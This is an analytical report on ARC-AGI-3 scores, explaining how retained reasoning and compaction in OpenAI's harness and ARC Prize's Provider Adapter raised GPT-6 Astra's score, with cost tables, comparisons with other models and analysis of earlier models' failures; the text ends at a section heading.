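OpenAI's harness kept the model's private reasoning available on later moves. It also condensed the record of a long game instead of deleting the oldest part, as the Standard harness does. In July 2026 OpenAI tried this on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Five weeks later ARC Prize had both features in its own software, under the name Provider Adapter, and Astra scored 99.9% with them.

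### Retained reasoning

OpenAI recommends that developers use its Responses API, which gives every response an identifier. When a harness sends the next frame of a game, it can include the identifier of the previous response, and OpenAI's computers then add the earlier conversation to the model's input. According to OpenAI, that conversation includes the private reasoning when the model is GPT-5.6. On move 13, the model can therefore read why it chose move 12.

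This method depends on OpenAI storing the responses, which it does for 30 days by default, according to its developer guide *Conversation state*. ARC Prize doesn't allow OpenAI to keep data from the unpublished games. When a customer doesn't allow storage, OpenAI sends the encrypted reasoning to the harness, which returns it with the next request. The Provider Adapter very probably does this for Astra. Lencevicius, who ran the adapter with a Google model, describes it as sending the model's earlier reasoning back with every request.

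Keeping the reasoning raises input costs, because OpenAI charges for the whole earlier conversation on each request. But a model that can read its earlier conclusions has less to work out again, which can save output tokens. Astra's output tokens cost five times as much as its input tokens.

According to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, GPT-5.6 keeps the reasoning from all earlier turns by default, while older models use only the reasoning from the current turn unless developers change the setting. Some other companies' models also keep earlier reasoning by default, and *Think or Remember* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 among them.

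### Compaction

Retained reasoning takes up space, so a long game fills the context window sooner. Compaction deals with this in three steps, which OpenAI describes in its developer documentation:

1. The developer sets a threshold, in tokens.
2. When the conversation crosses it, OpenAI's server produces a shorter version that carries forward the most important information and reasoning.
3. The server removes the older material, and the model continues from the shorter version.

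OpenAI's July harness had a threshold of 175,000 tokens, while the Standard harness has a limit of 175,000 characters. The two are nearly the same for the grids, which take about one token per cell. The model therefore gained mainly from what the harness put in the context, and little from the extra space.

OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement of Astra that each compaction of the record can leave out details, such as why an attempt to fix a program failed. It has therefore let Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of the conversation during long coding sessions in Codex, its coding tool.

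Lencevicius tested what tends to get lost when a summary replaces a model's old turns. In his artificial tasks, gpt-6-luna wrote the summary itself, and the prompt also invited it to take notes. It succeeded in 92% of cases when it had worked out the necessary fact from clues, but in only 43% when the task had shown it the fact. This result was exploratory, and he did not use OpenAI's own compaction. If it carries over to ARC-AGI-3, a rule that the player has worked out is fairly likely to be kept, but the position of an object that seemed unimportant at the time may be lost.

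### The same game at move 100

In the earlier example, the model works out on move 12 that a block moves only when the player stands next to a wall. It replies with just the name of an action and writes nothing down.

Suppose each move adds one frame and about 500 tokens of reasoning and visible text, or 4,600 tokens in all. With a threshold of 175,000 tokens, OpenAI's server would condense the conversation about every 38 moves, so roughly at moves 38 and 76. At move 100 the model would have the following:

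| | Standard harness | With both settings |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame | Yes | Yes |
| Recent moves in full | At most the last 42 | About the last 24 |
| Reasoning behind those moves | Only what the model wrote in its visible replies | Yes |
| Earlier moves | Gone | In condensed form |
| The rule from move 12 | Gone, unless the model works it out again | Available, if both compactions preserved it |

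With both settings, the model may have fewer old frames in its context window than with the Standard harness. OpenAI considers this an advantage in itself, because models perform slightly worse when the window is nearly full. Once the window fills, rolling truncation keeps it full for the rest of the game, whereas compaction empties most of it each time it runs.

Compaction can also happen much more often than in this example. In Lencevicius's runs with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the Provider Adapter condensed the conversation once every 5.6 moves on average. At that rate, a rule from move 12 would have to remain through about 15 compactions by move 100. The rate may be higher because some actions return several frames and Google's model probably needs more tokens for each grid.

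### OpenAI's experiment of 29 July

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on ARC Prize's leaderboard puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI examined recordings of the model's ARC-AGI-3 games and saw that it spent a long time on each action and made little progress.

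It attributed much of this to the Standard harness, which drops the model's private reasoning and deletes the oldest moves. Without the plans behind its earlier moves, the model had to interpret the game from scratch every time.

OpenAI then rebuilt the harness with the Responses API, switched on both settings and ran GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort on the 25 public games:

| | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
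|---|---|---|
| Score on the public set | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Output tokens | about 6 times as many | 1 |

In one game, no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

The drop in output tokens fits OpenAI's diagnosis. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that the API counts private reasoning as output. A game action takes only a few tokens, so most of the drop must have come from shorter reasoning. OpenAI also observed that the model thought less before each action and followed more coherent strategies when its earlier reasoning was available.

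The experiment has weaknesses. OpenAI tested its own model on games anyone can download, and reported one score for each harness without saying how much scores vary between runs. OpenAI also had a reason to want a higher score, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just set a record. Still, a 25-point jump across 25 games is unlikely to be luck, and ARC Prize's later runs with Astra went in the same direction.

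### Why a model might depend on these settings

OpenAI argues that its settings match how it trains and deploys its models. During training, a model reasons privately before it replies or uses a tool, and this reasoning stays in the conversation. If the conversation gets too long, OpenAI condenses it. ChatGPT and Codex work the same way.

If this is right, the Standard harness removes access to earlier reasoning that the model has learned to rely on. A model that could always reread its reasoning during training had little reason to copy its conclusions into its visible replies. In the Standard harness, it would keep leaving those conclusions in reasoning it can't see on the next move. Astra did write detailed notes in that harness, so a model can adapt to some extent.

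Outsiders can partly check OpenAI's claim about deployment, though not what it says about training. OpenAI's documentation supports the deployment claim for GPT-5.6, but the evidence for older models is less clear. OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.5 shows a conversation in which the API discards the reasoning between steps, although it advises developers to keep the reasoning during a series of tool calls. A harness that sent every frame as a new user message would therefore have lost GPT-5.5's reasoning even with OpenAI's default settings.

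### Which setting mattered more?

OpenAI published only the combined effect of the two settings, and ARC Prize's two setups for Astra also differ in both at once. The best attempt to separate them comes from Lencevicius, who used Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games. He started from the Standard harness and moved to the Provider Adapter in steps:

| Setup | Old turns | Prompt invites notes | Earlier reasoning available | Mean score |
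|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | Deleted | Yes | No | 9.2% |
| Summary with notes | Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1% |
| Summary without notes | Summarised | No | No | 36.3% |
| Provider Adapter | Summarised | No | Yes | 71.8% |

Summarising the old turns closed 86% of the gap between the two harnesses' scores, as long as the prompt still included an invitation to take notes. Removing that invitation lowered the score by 27 points, and then making the earlier reasoning available raised it by 36 points.

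This may mean that notes and retained reasoning partly serve the same purpose, since both let the model carry its conclusions to the next move. A model that takes good notes would then gain less from retained reasoning than one that takes poor notes.

But these numbers are uncertain. Lencevicius counted only one run for each game and setup, though two runs of the game ft09 with the Standard harness scored 58% and 18%. He replaced one ft09 run after raising the length limit for summaries, and counting the original run instead would lower retained reasoning's share of the gap from 57% to 35%. He also chose games on which the adapter was already known to help a lot.

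He also didn't test a setup in which the model kept its reasoning but the harness deleted old turns instead of compacting them. So the experiment gives some idea of what compaction does alone, but not of what retained reasoning does alone.

*VISTA* tested GPT-5.6 Sol itself. Giving the model pictures instead of text grids and looser limits on actions and time brought it to 51.7% on the public set. Adding a continuous conversation with OpenAI's compaction raised the score to 65.8%. This doesn't separate the effects of the settings either, because a continuous conversation presumably kept the model's reasoning too. The gain of 14 points is smaller than the 25 points in OpenAI's experiment, perhaps because the model started from a much higher score.

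Both settings probably helped Astra. Retained reasoning can help from the second move, but compaction can help only if the conversation reaches the threshold before the game ends. Beyond that, there is no good basis for estimating how much each setting contributed to Astra's gain.

### How ARC Prize came to use the two settings

ARC Prize and OpenAI had been discussing the problem before the July post. The Decoder reported that François Chollet mentioned "a lot of back and forth with OpenAI", especially about compaction. ARC Prize at first defended its standardised settings as the fair way to compare companies, but Chollet then accepted settings like OpenAI's.

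On 3 September ARC Prize announced that it would report results from both setups in future. Its testing policy now defines the Provider Adapter as a harness that uses context-management features designed by the provider, such as preserved reasoning and compaction.

ARC Prize has also published Provider Adapter results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Lencevicius used the same code for his runs. With Gemini, the harness asks the model to write a summary when the conversation gets too long, but for Astra, ARC Prize describes the compaction as OpenAI's own feature. So "Provider Adapter" refers to a type of setup whose details can differ between companies.

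### Is it the same harness as in OpenAI's footnote?

OpenAI attributed the 99.9% to "our responses API harness", with two changed settings, in the footnote to its launch announcement. ARC Prize attributed the same score to its Provider Adapter. Both descriptions almost certainly refer to the same run.

The score comes from the semi-private set, which ARC Prize doesn't give to AI companies, so OpenAI could not properly have run this test itself. ARC Prize's table contains the 99.9% and the 98.6% from OpenAI's draft. When Fortune asked OpenAI about its figures, it pointed to ARC Prize's assessment.

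The July harness and the Provider Adapter are separate programs. OpenAI built the harness for its own experiment, while ARC Prize maintains the adapter in its public repository. Both have the same two features, and the version of the adapter that Lencevicius used also has the same threshold of 175,000 tokens. It is unclear whether ARC Prize reused any of OpenAI's code.

The footnote's "two settings" is also slightly incomplete. In the September version of the code, the Provider Adapter omits the sentence that invites the model to take notes, and it uses the provider's own conversation format instead of plain text. Omitting the sentence probably didn't raise Astra's score, since removing it lowered Gemini's score in Lencevicius's runs.

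OpenAI also wrote that the changes "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". This is a fair description of the features, which any developer can use for any task. OpenAI's documentation illustrates compaction with a long coding session and a trip to Kyoto. But OpenAI chose to use the features here after studying ARC-AGI-3 games and looking for the cause of a low score.

### What the adapter does not add

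The Provider Adapter doesn't let Astra run code. ARC Prize promises to declare any exception to its no-tools rule. Its post about Astra describes programs the model wrote, such as maze_solver.py for a game with moving guards, but these come from separate runs that didn't contribute to the 99.9% score. Those runs used the PRO-LONG harness, which gave Astra a protected environment for running code.

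ARC Prize does not describe the harness as giving any hints about the games. Keeping a model's reasoning preserves its conclusions, including mistaken ones, but adds no information about the rules. The code is public, so readers can check it for hints.

The available actions stay the same too. ARC Prize treats them as part of the task, and human players use the same actions through buttons and keys. A model with the adapter still has to explore by making moves that count towards its score.

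### What ARC Prize cannot see

With the Standard harness, Astra carries only text from one move to the next. ARC Prize can read all of this text, which is how it could quote Astra's notes on the player's position in wa30.

With the Provider Adapter, much of the model's memory is unreadable to ARC Prize. ARC Prize can get at most a token count for the private reasoning and, for some models, a summary of it. OpenAI also encrypts the condensed conversation and doesn't intend people to interpret it. ARC Prize can still see the frames, the actions and the visible replies.

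If Astra uses a rule on move 200 that it first applied on move 20, ARC Prize can see both moves but can't tell whether the condensed conversation still contained the rule or Astra worked it out again. This makes the 99.9% run less useful for studying how the model learns, even though Astra's actions are fully recorded.

It also means that ARC Prize has to trust OpenAI to put only material from the game into the condensed version. There is no sign that OpenAI added anything else. The Standard harness requires some trust in OpenAI too, but with it OpenAI controls less of the model's memory.

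## How much of the gap comes from the harness?

At the same reasoning effort, Astra scored between 35.9 and 80.5 points higher with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness. The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ by 37.2 points, near the bottom of that range.

Both setups used the same model, so apart from chance, the whole gap comes from the harness. It is harder to say how much of Astra's lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, comes from the harness. At max effort, the new model probably contributed more than half of that lead.

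### All twelve results

ARC Prize published these scores and costs for the 55 semi-private games. The gaps are simple subtraction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap (points) | Cost, Standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
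| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The 62.7% score was measured at max effort and the 99.9% score at high effort. When both setups use the same effort level, the gap is 35.9 points at max and 45.1 at high. The average gap across all six effort levels is about 54 points.

Each of the 55 games is worth 1.8 points, so the gap at max effort equals about 20 games. With the adapter, high effort scored 99.9% and max effort 98.6%, but that difference is less than one game, so it means very little.

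ARC Prize gives no margin of error for these single runs, but luck can't plausibly explain the gap, since the lowest adapter score is 34 points above the highest Standard score. Luck could explain some of the smaller differences within each column.

### What reasoning effort changed

With the Standard harness, Astra's scores range over 45 points depending on the effort setting. With the adapter they range over just 3.

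ARC Prize doesn't explain the contrast, but part of the reason must be that all six adapter scores are so close to 100% that extra effort could barely raise them. Effort might still matter with the adapter on harder games.

Some of the rest may have the same cause as Sol's low scores. If Astra also had to interpret the game from scratch on every turn, how much it could think in a single turn would matter much more with the Standard harness. This is an inference from an older model, and nobody has published a test of it on Astra.

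The ceiling also limits the gap at each effort level to the points that Astra missed with the Standard harness. The adapter recovered about 95% or more of those points at every level. The gap at low effort is large because Astra scored so poorly there with the Standard harness, not because the adapter worked especially well.

It is still odd that "none" beat "low" by almost 18 points with the Standard harness. With the adapter, "low" scored higher, as expected, with 98.0% against 96.7% for "none". That would fit the idea that the loss of private reasoning caused the odd result, but a difference of 1.3 points is too small to show much.

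The results at "none" are also evidence about which of the adapter's two main features helped more. If Astra really did no private reasoning at that setting, the adapter had no earlier reasoning to preserve, so most of the 61.5-point gain with the adapter would have to come from compaction, with perhaps some from smaller differences in prompt and message format. Lencevicius's runs with Gemini also suggested that replacing deleted turns with a summary helps a lot by itself.

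This doesn't replace testing each feature separately. ARC Prize doesn't report how much private reasoning Astra produced at each effort level. Retained reasoning could matter much more at higher effort than at "none", because Astra presumably does more of its thinking in private there.

### Why the better scores cost less

The adapter runs were cheaper at every effort level, by 34% at max and by as much as 60% at medium. All six cost $118,336 in total, about half the $240,167 for the Standard runs.

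More reasoning effort also tended to lower the cost. With the adapter, the cost fell at every step from none to max. With the Standard harness, the max run was the cheapest of the six and cost about half as much as the run with no reasoning. This is surprising because more private reasoning uses more output tokens, which are expensive.

The likely reason is that more thinking lets the model finish in fewer moves. The harness resends the record on every move, so each wasted move costs money even if the model barely thinks about it. ARC Prize doesn't give this explanation, though, and its post gives action counts only for the max run with the adapter, so it's unclear how much of the saving comes from shorter games.

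The Standard run at low effort doesn't fit the pattern. It had the worst score, yet it cost less than the runs at none, medium and high. ARC Prize doesn't explain this either. Perhaps Astra got stuck early in many games and reached the cut-off after relatively few moves.

A spending limit could also have affected the results. ARC Prize announced a hard maximum cost per game in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, a series of posts about an earlier model. If such a limit stopped some of Astra's games, it would have affected the more expensive Standard runs most, and part of the gap would come from the budget rather than from memory.

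ARC Prize's post about Astra mentions no such limit. The old $10,000 limit, spread evenly over 55 games, would allow $182 per game, but even Astra's cheapest run averaged $315. So the old limit can't have applied, though a higher one may have.

ARC Prize paid its human participants about $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses. Astra cost about 27 times as much in the 99.9% run (about $342 per game) and about 37 times as much in the 62.7% run (about $475).

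ARC Prize also calculated that the energy a participant's brain uses costs 0.067 cents per game. That figure is a poor comparison with OpenAI's prices, which have to cover much more than electricity, such as the computers.

### Speed and tokens

ARC Prize reports that the adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens in total. The comparison covers 167 "game-reasoning pairs" that Astra solved with both harnesses. A pair is one game at one effort level, so a game can appear up to six times. The pairs come from both the public and semi-private sets.

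Those two sets contain 80 games. If ARC Prize ran all of them at all six levels, there were 480 possible pairs, and the comparison covers only 35% of them. Astra failed the other 313 with at least one of the harnesses. On the semi-private games, the failing harness was nearly always the Standard one, judging by the adapter scores.

The comparison therefore leaves out most of the games that Astra solved only with the adapter. The remaining games are probably easier and shorter than average. The adapter might save more tokens in long games, because the Standard harness would delete more of the record and the model would have to work out more of it again. But Astra may have used few tokens in games it failed early with the Standard harness, and including those games would make the adapter look worse.

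The costs are a useful check on the token saving because they cover all 55 semi-private games, whether or not Astra solved them. The adapter cut costs by 51% across the six levels. Costs don't track token counts exactly, since input, output and repeated text have different prices, but there is no sign that leaving out the unsolved games greatly exaggerated the token saving.

The time fell by 73%, considerably more than the number of tokens did. A large drop in output could explain this, because a model produces its output piece by piece, which usually takes longer than reading the same amount of input. Sol's output tokens fell to a sixth in OpenAI's July experiment. But ARC Prize doesn't give separate input and output figures for Astra, and elapsed time can also depend on how busy OpenAI's servers were.

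### How much came from the new model?

OpenAI's launch table lists Astra at 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%. Sol's score comes from the Standard harness and Astra's from the adapter, so both the model and the harness changed. A reader who misses the footnote would credit the new model with the entire 92-point difference.

To separate the two effects, one would need four scores from the same games at the same effort. ARC Prize has published three of them:

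| Max effort, semi-private set | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | No published score |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The score rises 90.8 points, from 7.8% to 98.6%. If we change the model first and the harness second, the new model adds 54.9 of those points (about 60%) and the adapter adds the other 35.9 (about 40%).

One could just as well change the harness first, crediting the adapter with whatever it adds to Sol's score and the new model with the rest. That calculation requires the missing score.

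OpenAI's July experiment gives only a rough idea of it. Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% there, but on the public games, where it also did better with the Standard harness. One could assume that Sol would gain the same 25 points on the semi-private games and reach about 33%. Or one could assume that its score would multiply by the same factor, about 2.9, and reach about 22%. The split depends on the choice:

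| Order of the changes | Points from the harness | Points from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model first, from published scores | 35.9 | 54.9 |
| Harness first, if Sol gains 25 points | 25.0 | 65.8 |
| Harness first, if Sol's score multiplies by 2.9 | 14.7 | 76.1 |

If either guess is about right, the adapter helps Astra 11 to 21 points more than it would help Sol. Those extra points appear only when the better model is combined with the better harness, so neither accounts for them alone. Perhaps a good memory helps a model more when the conclusions it stores are better.

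This is why adding the harness gain measured on Sol to the gain from the new model doesn't give Astra's score of 99.9%. With Sol's gain of 25 points, the sum is 7.8 + 25 + 54.9 = 87.7%, about 12 points too low. The sum is correct with Astra's own harness gain, but only because that gain is defined as the difference between Astra's two scores.

In the second order, the harness would account for more than half of the rise only if Sol scored over 53% with the adapter on the semi-private games. That seems unlikely, since OpenAI got Sol to only 38.3% on the public games with the same two features. So at max effort, the new model probably contributed more than the harness in either order.

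The harness's share is different at low effort, where Astra scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter. If the model is changed first, the harness would account for over 80% of the rise, whatever Sol scored at that level. Any figure for the harness's share therefore needs to specify the effort level.

A change in the Standard harness between the two models' tests could also distort the comparison. One known change added a sentence inviting models to carry notes forward. ARC Prize linked to that change in its posts about Opus 4.8, where it also called the model's 1.5% a record, so the posts must predate Sol's 7.8%. Sol and Astra were therefore most likely both tested with the added sentence, so it is unlikely to explain the jump from 7.8% to 62.7%.

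### Did the score come "from a harness, not the model"?

According to TNW's headline, Astra's score came from the harness. This is true of the last 37 points of the 99.9%. TNW supports its claim with a comparison in which Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at max effort.

The headline is wrong as an explanation of the whole 99.9%. Astra scored 62.7% without the adapter, eight times Sol's score in the same harness. TNW itself calls this the like-for-like comparison and an "enormous jump", which is hard to reconcile with "not the model".

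An adapter also doesn't raise every model's score to 99.9%. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores up to 20 November 2026, gives Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 35%. The list doesn't specify the harness, but it gives Astra's higher score, 99.9%, and ARC Prize has also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash with the adapter. So 35% is probably Gemini's score with the adapter, or at least its adapter score is no higher than that.

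The best evidence for TNW's view comes from a different harness. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public set. Their harness does far more than the adapter, because it has the model write each game's rules as a program and test them. The researchers also reran games that scored below 80 at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. Their result shows that software can raise an older model to a high score on the public games, but it doesn't show that two memory features can.

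### Adapter runs since September

ARC Prize doesn't appear to have tested GPT-5.6 Sol with an adapter on the semi-private set, so the comparison above still lacks that score. Its list still had the model at 7.78% in November. The list also has GPT-6.1 Sol at 96.37%, but that is a newer model.

ARC Prize has tested several newer models in both setups. Most of the figures below come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, which reports results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. The figure used as the adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's list. It is almost certainly an adapter result, because Faisal gives the model's Standard score as 81.2%.

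| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |

The gap is smaller for models with higher Standard scores. This may be because they have less room to improve, not because they depend less on the adapter. A model that scores 81.2% can gain at most 18.8 points.

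The same ceiling makes it hard to compare the adapter scores. ARC Prize's list gives GPT-6 Astra's score as 99.95%, so across all 55 games it missed points worth less than 3% of one game. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 7.6 points more than GPT-6 Astra with the Standard harness, but with the adapter it could hardly score higher, however much better it is.

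## How far ahead of earlier models was Astra, and how did it play?

With the Standard harness, Astra scored eight times as high as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and about twice as high as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had set the record in July. It also seems to have played differently. Earlier models often noticed what an action did but drew the wrong conclusion about the game. Astra kept short, exact notes on its plans and the state of the game. With the Provider Adapter, it needed about half as many actions as people did.

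### The scores from March to December

When ARC Prize launched the test on 25 March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The best was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.50%, according to Buntz. The table shows Standard-harness scores since then. Its last column gives the number of the 55 semi-private games a model would have to play perfectly to get its score if it got zero in all the others. For Sol's 7.8%, that number is 4.3.

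| Date | Model | Standard harness | Worth in games (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 0.3 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 0.2 |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | 0.1 |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 0.8 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 4.3 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 16.6 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 34.5 |
| By 4 December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 27.4 |
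| By 4 December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 38.7 |
| By 4 December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 44.7 |

The figure for Opus 5 comes from OpenAI's launch table, and the last three come from Faisal. Anthropic's Fable models had no official score when Astra came out, so they are missing from the earlier part of the series.

The ranking of models that scored below 1% means very little. In a game with six levels, a player who matches the human baseline on the first level and then gets stuck earns 1/21 of the game's score, or 4.8%. GPT-5.5's score equals about five such first levels, and Opus 4.7's about two. ARC Prize changed the scoring rules in April, which raised scores by about half a percentage point, as much as the best model scored at launch.

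Opus 4.8 then took the record with 1.5%, in a run that cost about $10,000. In a reply included in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a user called Tre Smith asked about the margin of error and whether such low scores could show which model was ahead. The question was fair, since 1.5% is less than one game out of 55.

Scores began to rise sharply in July. Sol scored five times as high as Opus 4.8, a result the newsletter writer Alberto called both "scandalously bad and scandalously good" in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Later that month, Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as Sol.

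ARC Prize describes Astra as "a noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do. Astra scored 32.5 points higher than Opus 5, the largest gain in the table. But scores were already rising fast before Astra, and as a multiple of the previous record, its gain was smaller than the two before it.

The lead over Opus 5 is also a little uncertain because ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at high effort. Astra scored 54.8% at high effort, which would make its lead about 25 points, but "high" doesn't necessarily mean the same amount of thinking at both companies.

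### Why 62.7% should be compared with 7.8%

In the Standard harness, with both models at max effort, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, a difference of about 55 points. The Next Web (2026), in its launch coverage, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. Astra's higher score came from a different harness, so that gap also includes the effect of the adapter.

Comparing the two models with OpenAI's memory features switched on would also be fair, but ARC Prize has published no such score for Sol. OpenAI estimated that Sol would score "in the ballpark of ~30%" with the same kind of harness, according to a note on the launch scorecard quoted by Hacker News commenter intenex. This is close to what OpenAI's July experiment with Sol would suggest.

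If the estimate is right, Astra leads Sol by about 70 points with the memory features, compared with 55 in the Standard harness. But its score is then only about three times Sol's, instead of eight times. Comparing 99.9% with 7.8% makes Astra's score look almost thirteen times as high, yet OpenAI's scorecard shows 7.8% as Sol's score and gives the estimate only in the note. intenex calls this "extremely misleading" and suspects that OpenAI didn't want to raise Sol's score because it would then have had to raise Opus 5's too. The motive is speculation, but the criticism of the scorecard is justified.

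### The newer models

By December at least two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's own GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the original Astra's 62.7% with the Standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored lower than the original Astra had in September.

The Brazilian technology site TecStudio reported on 18 November that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% (*GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026). It used the Provider Adapter, as GPT-6 Astra had when it reached 99.9%.

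Which model scores higher depends on the harness. With the Standard harness, Fable 5.2 is 10.9 points, or six games, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. With the adapter, it is 2.3 points behind, or a little over one game, but that gap means little when the scores are so close to the maximum.

### The 2026 competition

ARC Prize also runs a yearly competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. Entrants can't use models like Astra, because their programs have to run offline with limited computing power. ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on 4 December, and Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56%. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came second. Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3.

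The winning score is higher than Astra's 62.7%, but this doesn't mean that Tufa Labs has a better model, because the competition uses different unpublished games and entrants may build software specifically for them. Tufa Labs had already won an interim prize in June with an entry called The Duck. According to ARC Prize, it used Qwen 3.6 27B, a small open model, which played by writing and running Python code. The model could view the board as a picture or as text and zoom in on parts of it.

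The Duck deleted its oldest messages when the conversation got too long, much as the Standard harness does. This may have done less damage than in the Standard harness because the Duck also stored the game state in Python variables. Tufa Labs found that hand-designed tools made the model play worse, and attributed its progress to better base models and using pictures. It is unclear how much of the June entry remained in the one that scored 72.56%.

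The other two winning entries in June did not let the model run code. They showed it pictures of the board and asked for its next actions in a fixed format. Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, who came third, noted that results on the public games did not predict an entry's leaderboard rank well.

There was also a competition for ARC-AGI-2, the previous test, which consists of static puzzles. Chen won with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Three other teams passed 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen's result earned the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

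### Three ways in which earlier models failed

On 1 May ARC Prize published an analysis of 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 playing the public games. Its staff wrote down a strategy that works for each game, had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common kinds of failure.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a pattern shown in the top left corner. Opus 4.7 had identified the action that turned the container by its fourth step, and the one that poured or dipped the paint by its sixth. It never combined the two findings, and it scored zero.

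Opus 4.7 came even closer in cn04, though it scored zero there too. At step 23 it found the right approach, rotating a shape and then placing it. But it misidentified the goal as making whole shapes overlap, and it mistook changes in the top row for progress.

The second kind of failure came from the models' training. The models kept mistaking the games for ones they already knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong, and wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply. In ls20, the player has to change a symbol until it matches a target. GPT-5.5 treated it as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, and scored zero.

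In the third kind, a model solved a level without learning how the game worked. Opus 4.7 played the first level of ka59 as if a click teleported its character, and the level could be solved that way, so it finished in 37 actions. The second level required the player to match shapes and push things, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and never finished it. Opus scored 2.04% for the game because first levels count for little.

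A correct start didn't always help either. In ar25, Opus worked out by step 4 that movements were mirrored, and it solved the first level. On the second level, it discovered that the mirror axis could move, but only at step 227. It then invented rules about punching holes and flipping things, and finished with a score of 0.15%.

Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory quickly and act on it, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 generated more theories and was more likely to mention the right one, but had trouble choosing among them. In the game ar25, it identified the mirror effect but then kept suggesting that the game might be like Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi.

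ARC Prize attributes these failures to the models, but the Standard harness may have contributed. A model that lost a good idea along with its private reasoning would look as if it had failed to commit to the idea. Such a loss can't explain the failure in ka59, though, where Opus held on to a mistaken theory for too long.

### Astra's notes

ARC Prize published several of the notes that Astra wrote to itself during games. In s5i5, the player changes the length and direction of coloured mechanisms by clicking on controls. At frame 219, Astra's notes included the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The 8 and the 10 stand for colours, so the plan reads:

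1. Extend the colour-8 mechanism to length 3.
2. Pull the colour-10 mechanism back to length 2.
3. Shorten the colour-8 mechanism to length 1.

The third step undoes the first. Astra presumably needed the colour-8 mechanism out only while it moved the other one, which means it was planning several steps ahead.

To carry out the plan, Astra also has to know where to click. A note from frame 235 gives the position of each control as "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)". This most likely means that clicking cell (39,4) shortens the colour-9 mechanism and clicking (59,11) lengthens the colour-14 one. Another note, which begins with "L8" for level 8, records the lengths of the mechanisms and how far the hub has turned.

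These notes show three differences from the earlier failures. Astra had worked out what each control did and used that to make a plan, which Opus 4.7 failed to do in cd82. It described the game by colours, lengths and positions, without referring to Tetris or any other known game. Levels come in a fixed order, so it must have solved seven by frame 219, which means it had learned more than how to get through the first one.

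ARC Prize says that other models have written similar notes, but that Astra's were unusually precise and compact. It calls them a shorthand that Astra made up as it played, not a complete programming language.

A few quoted notes are weaker evidence than a study of 160 recordings. ARC Prize chose them because they were impressive, and its post has no similar analysis of the games that Astra failed with the Standard harness. Astra lost up to 37 points on those games, so it would be useful to know whether the old failures still occurred in them. Astra may also have seen some of the public games in training. That doesn't explain its scores on the semi-private games, but it is a reason to be cautious about how well Astra seemed to understand any one public game.

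### Fewer actions than people

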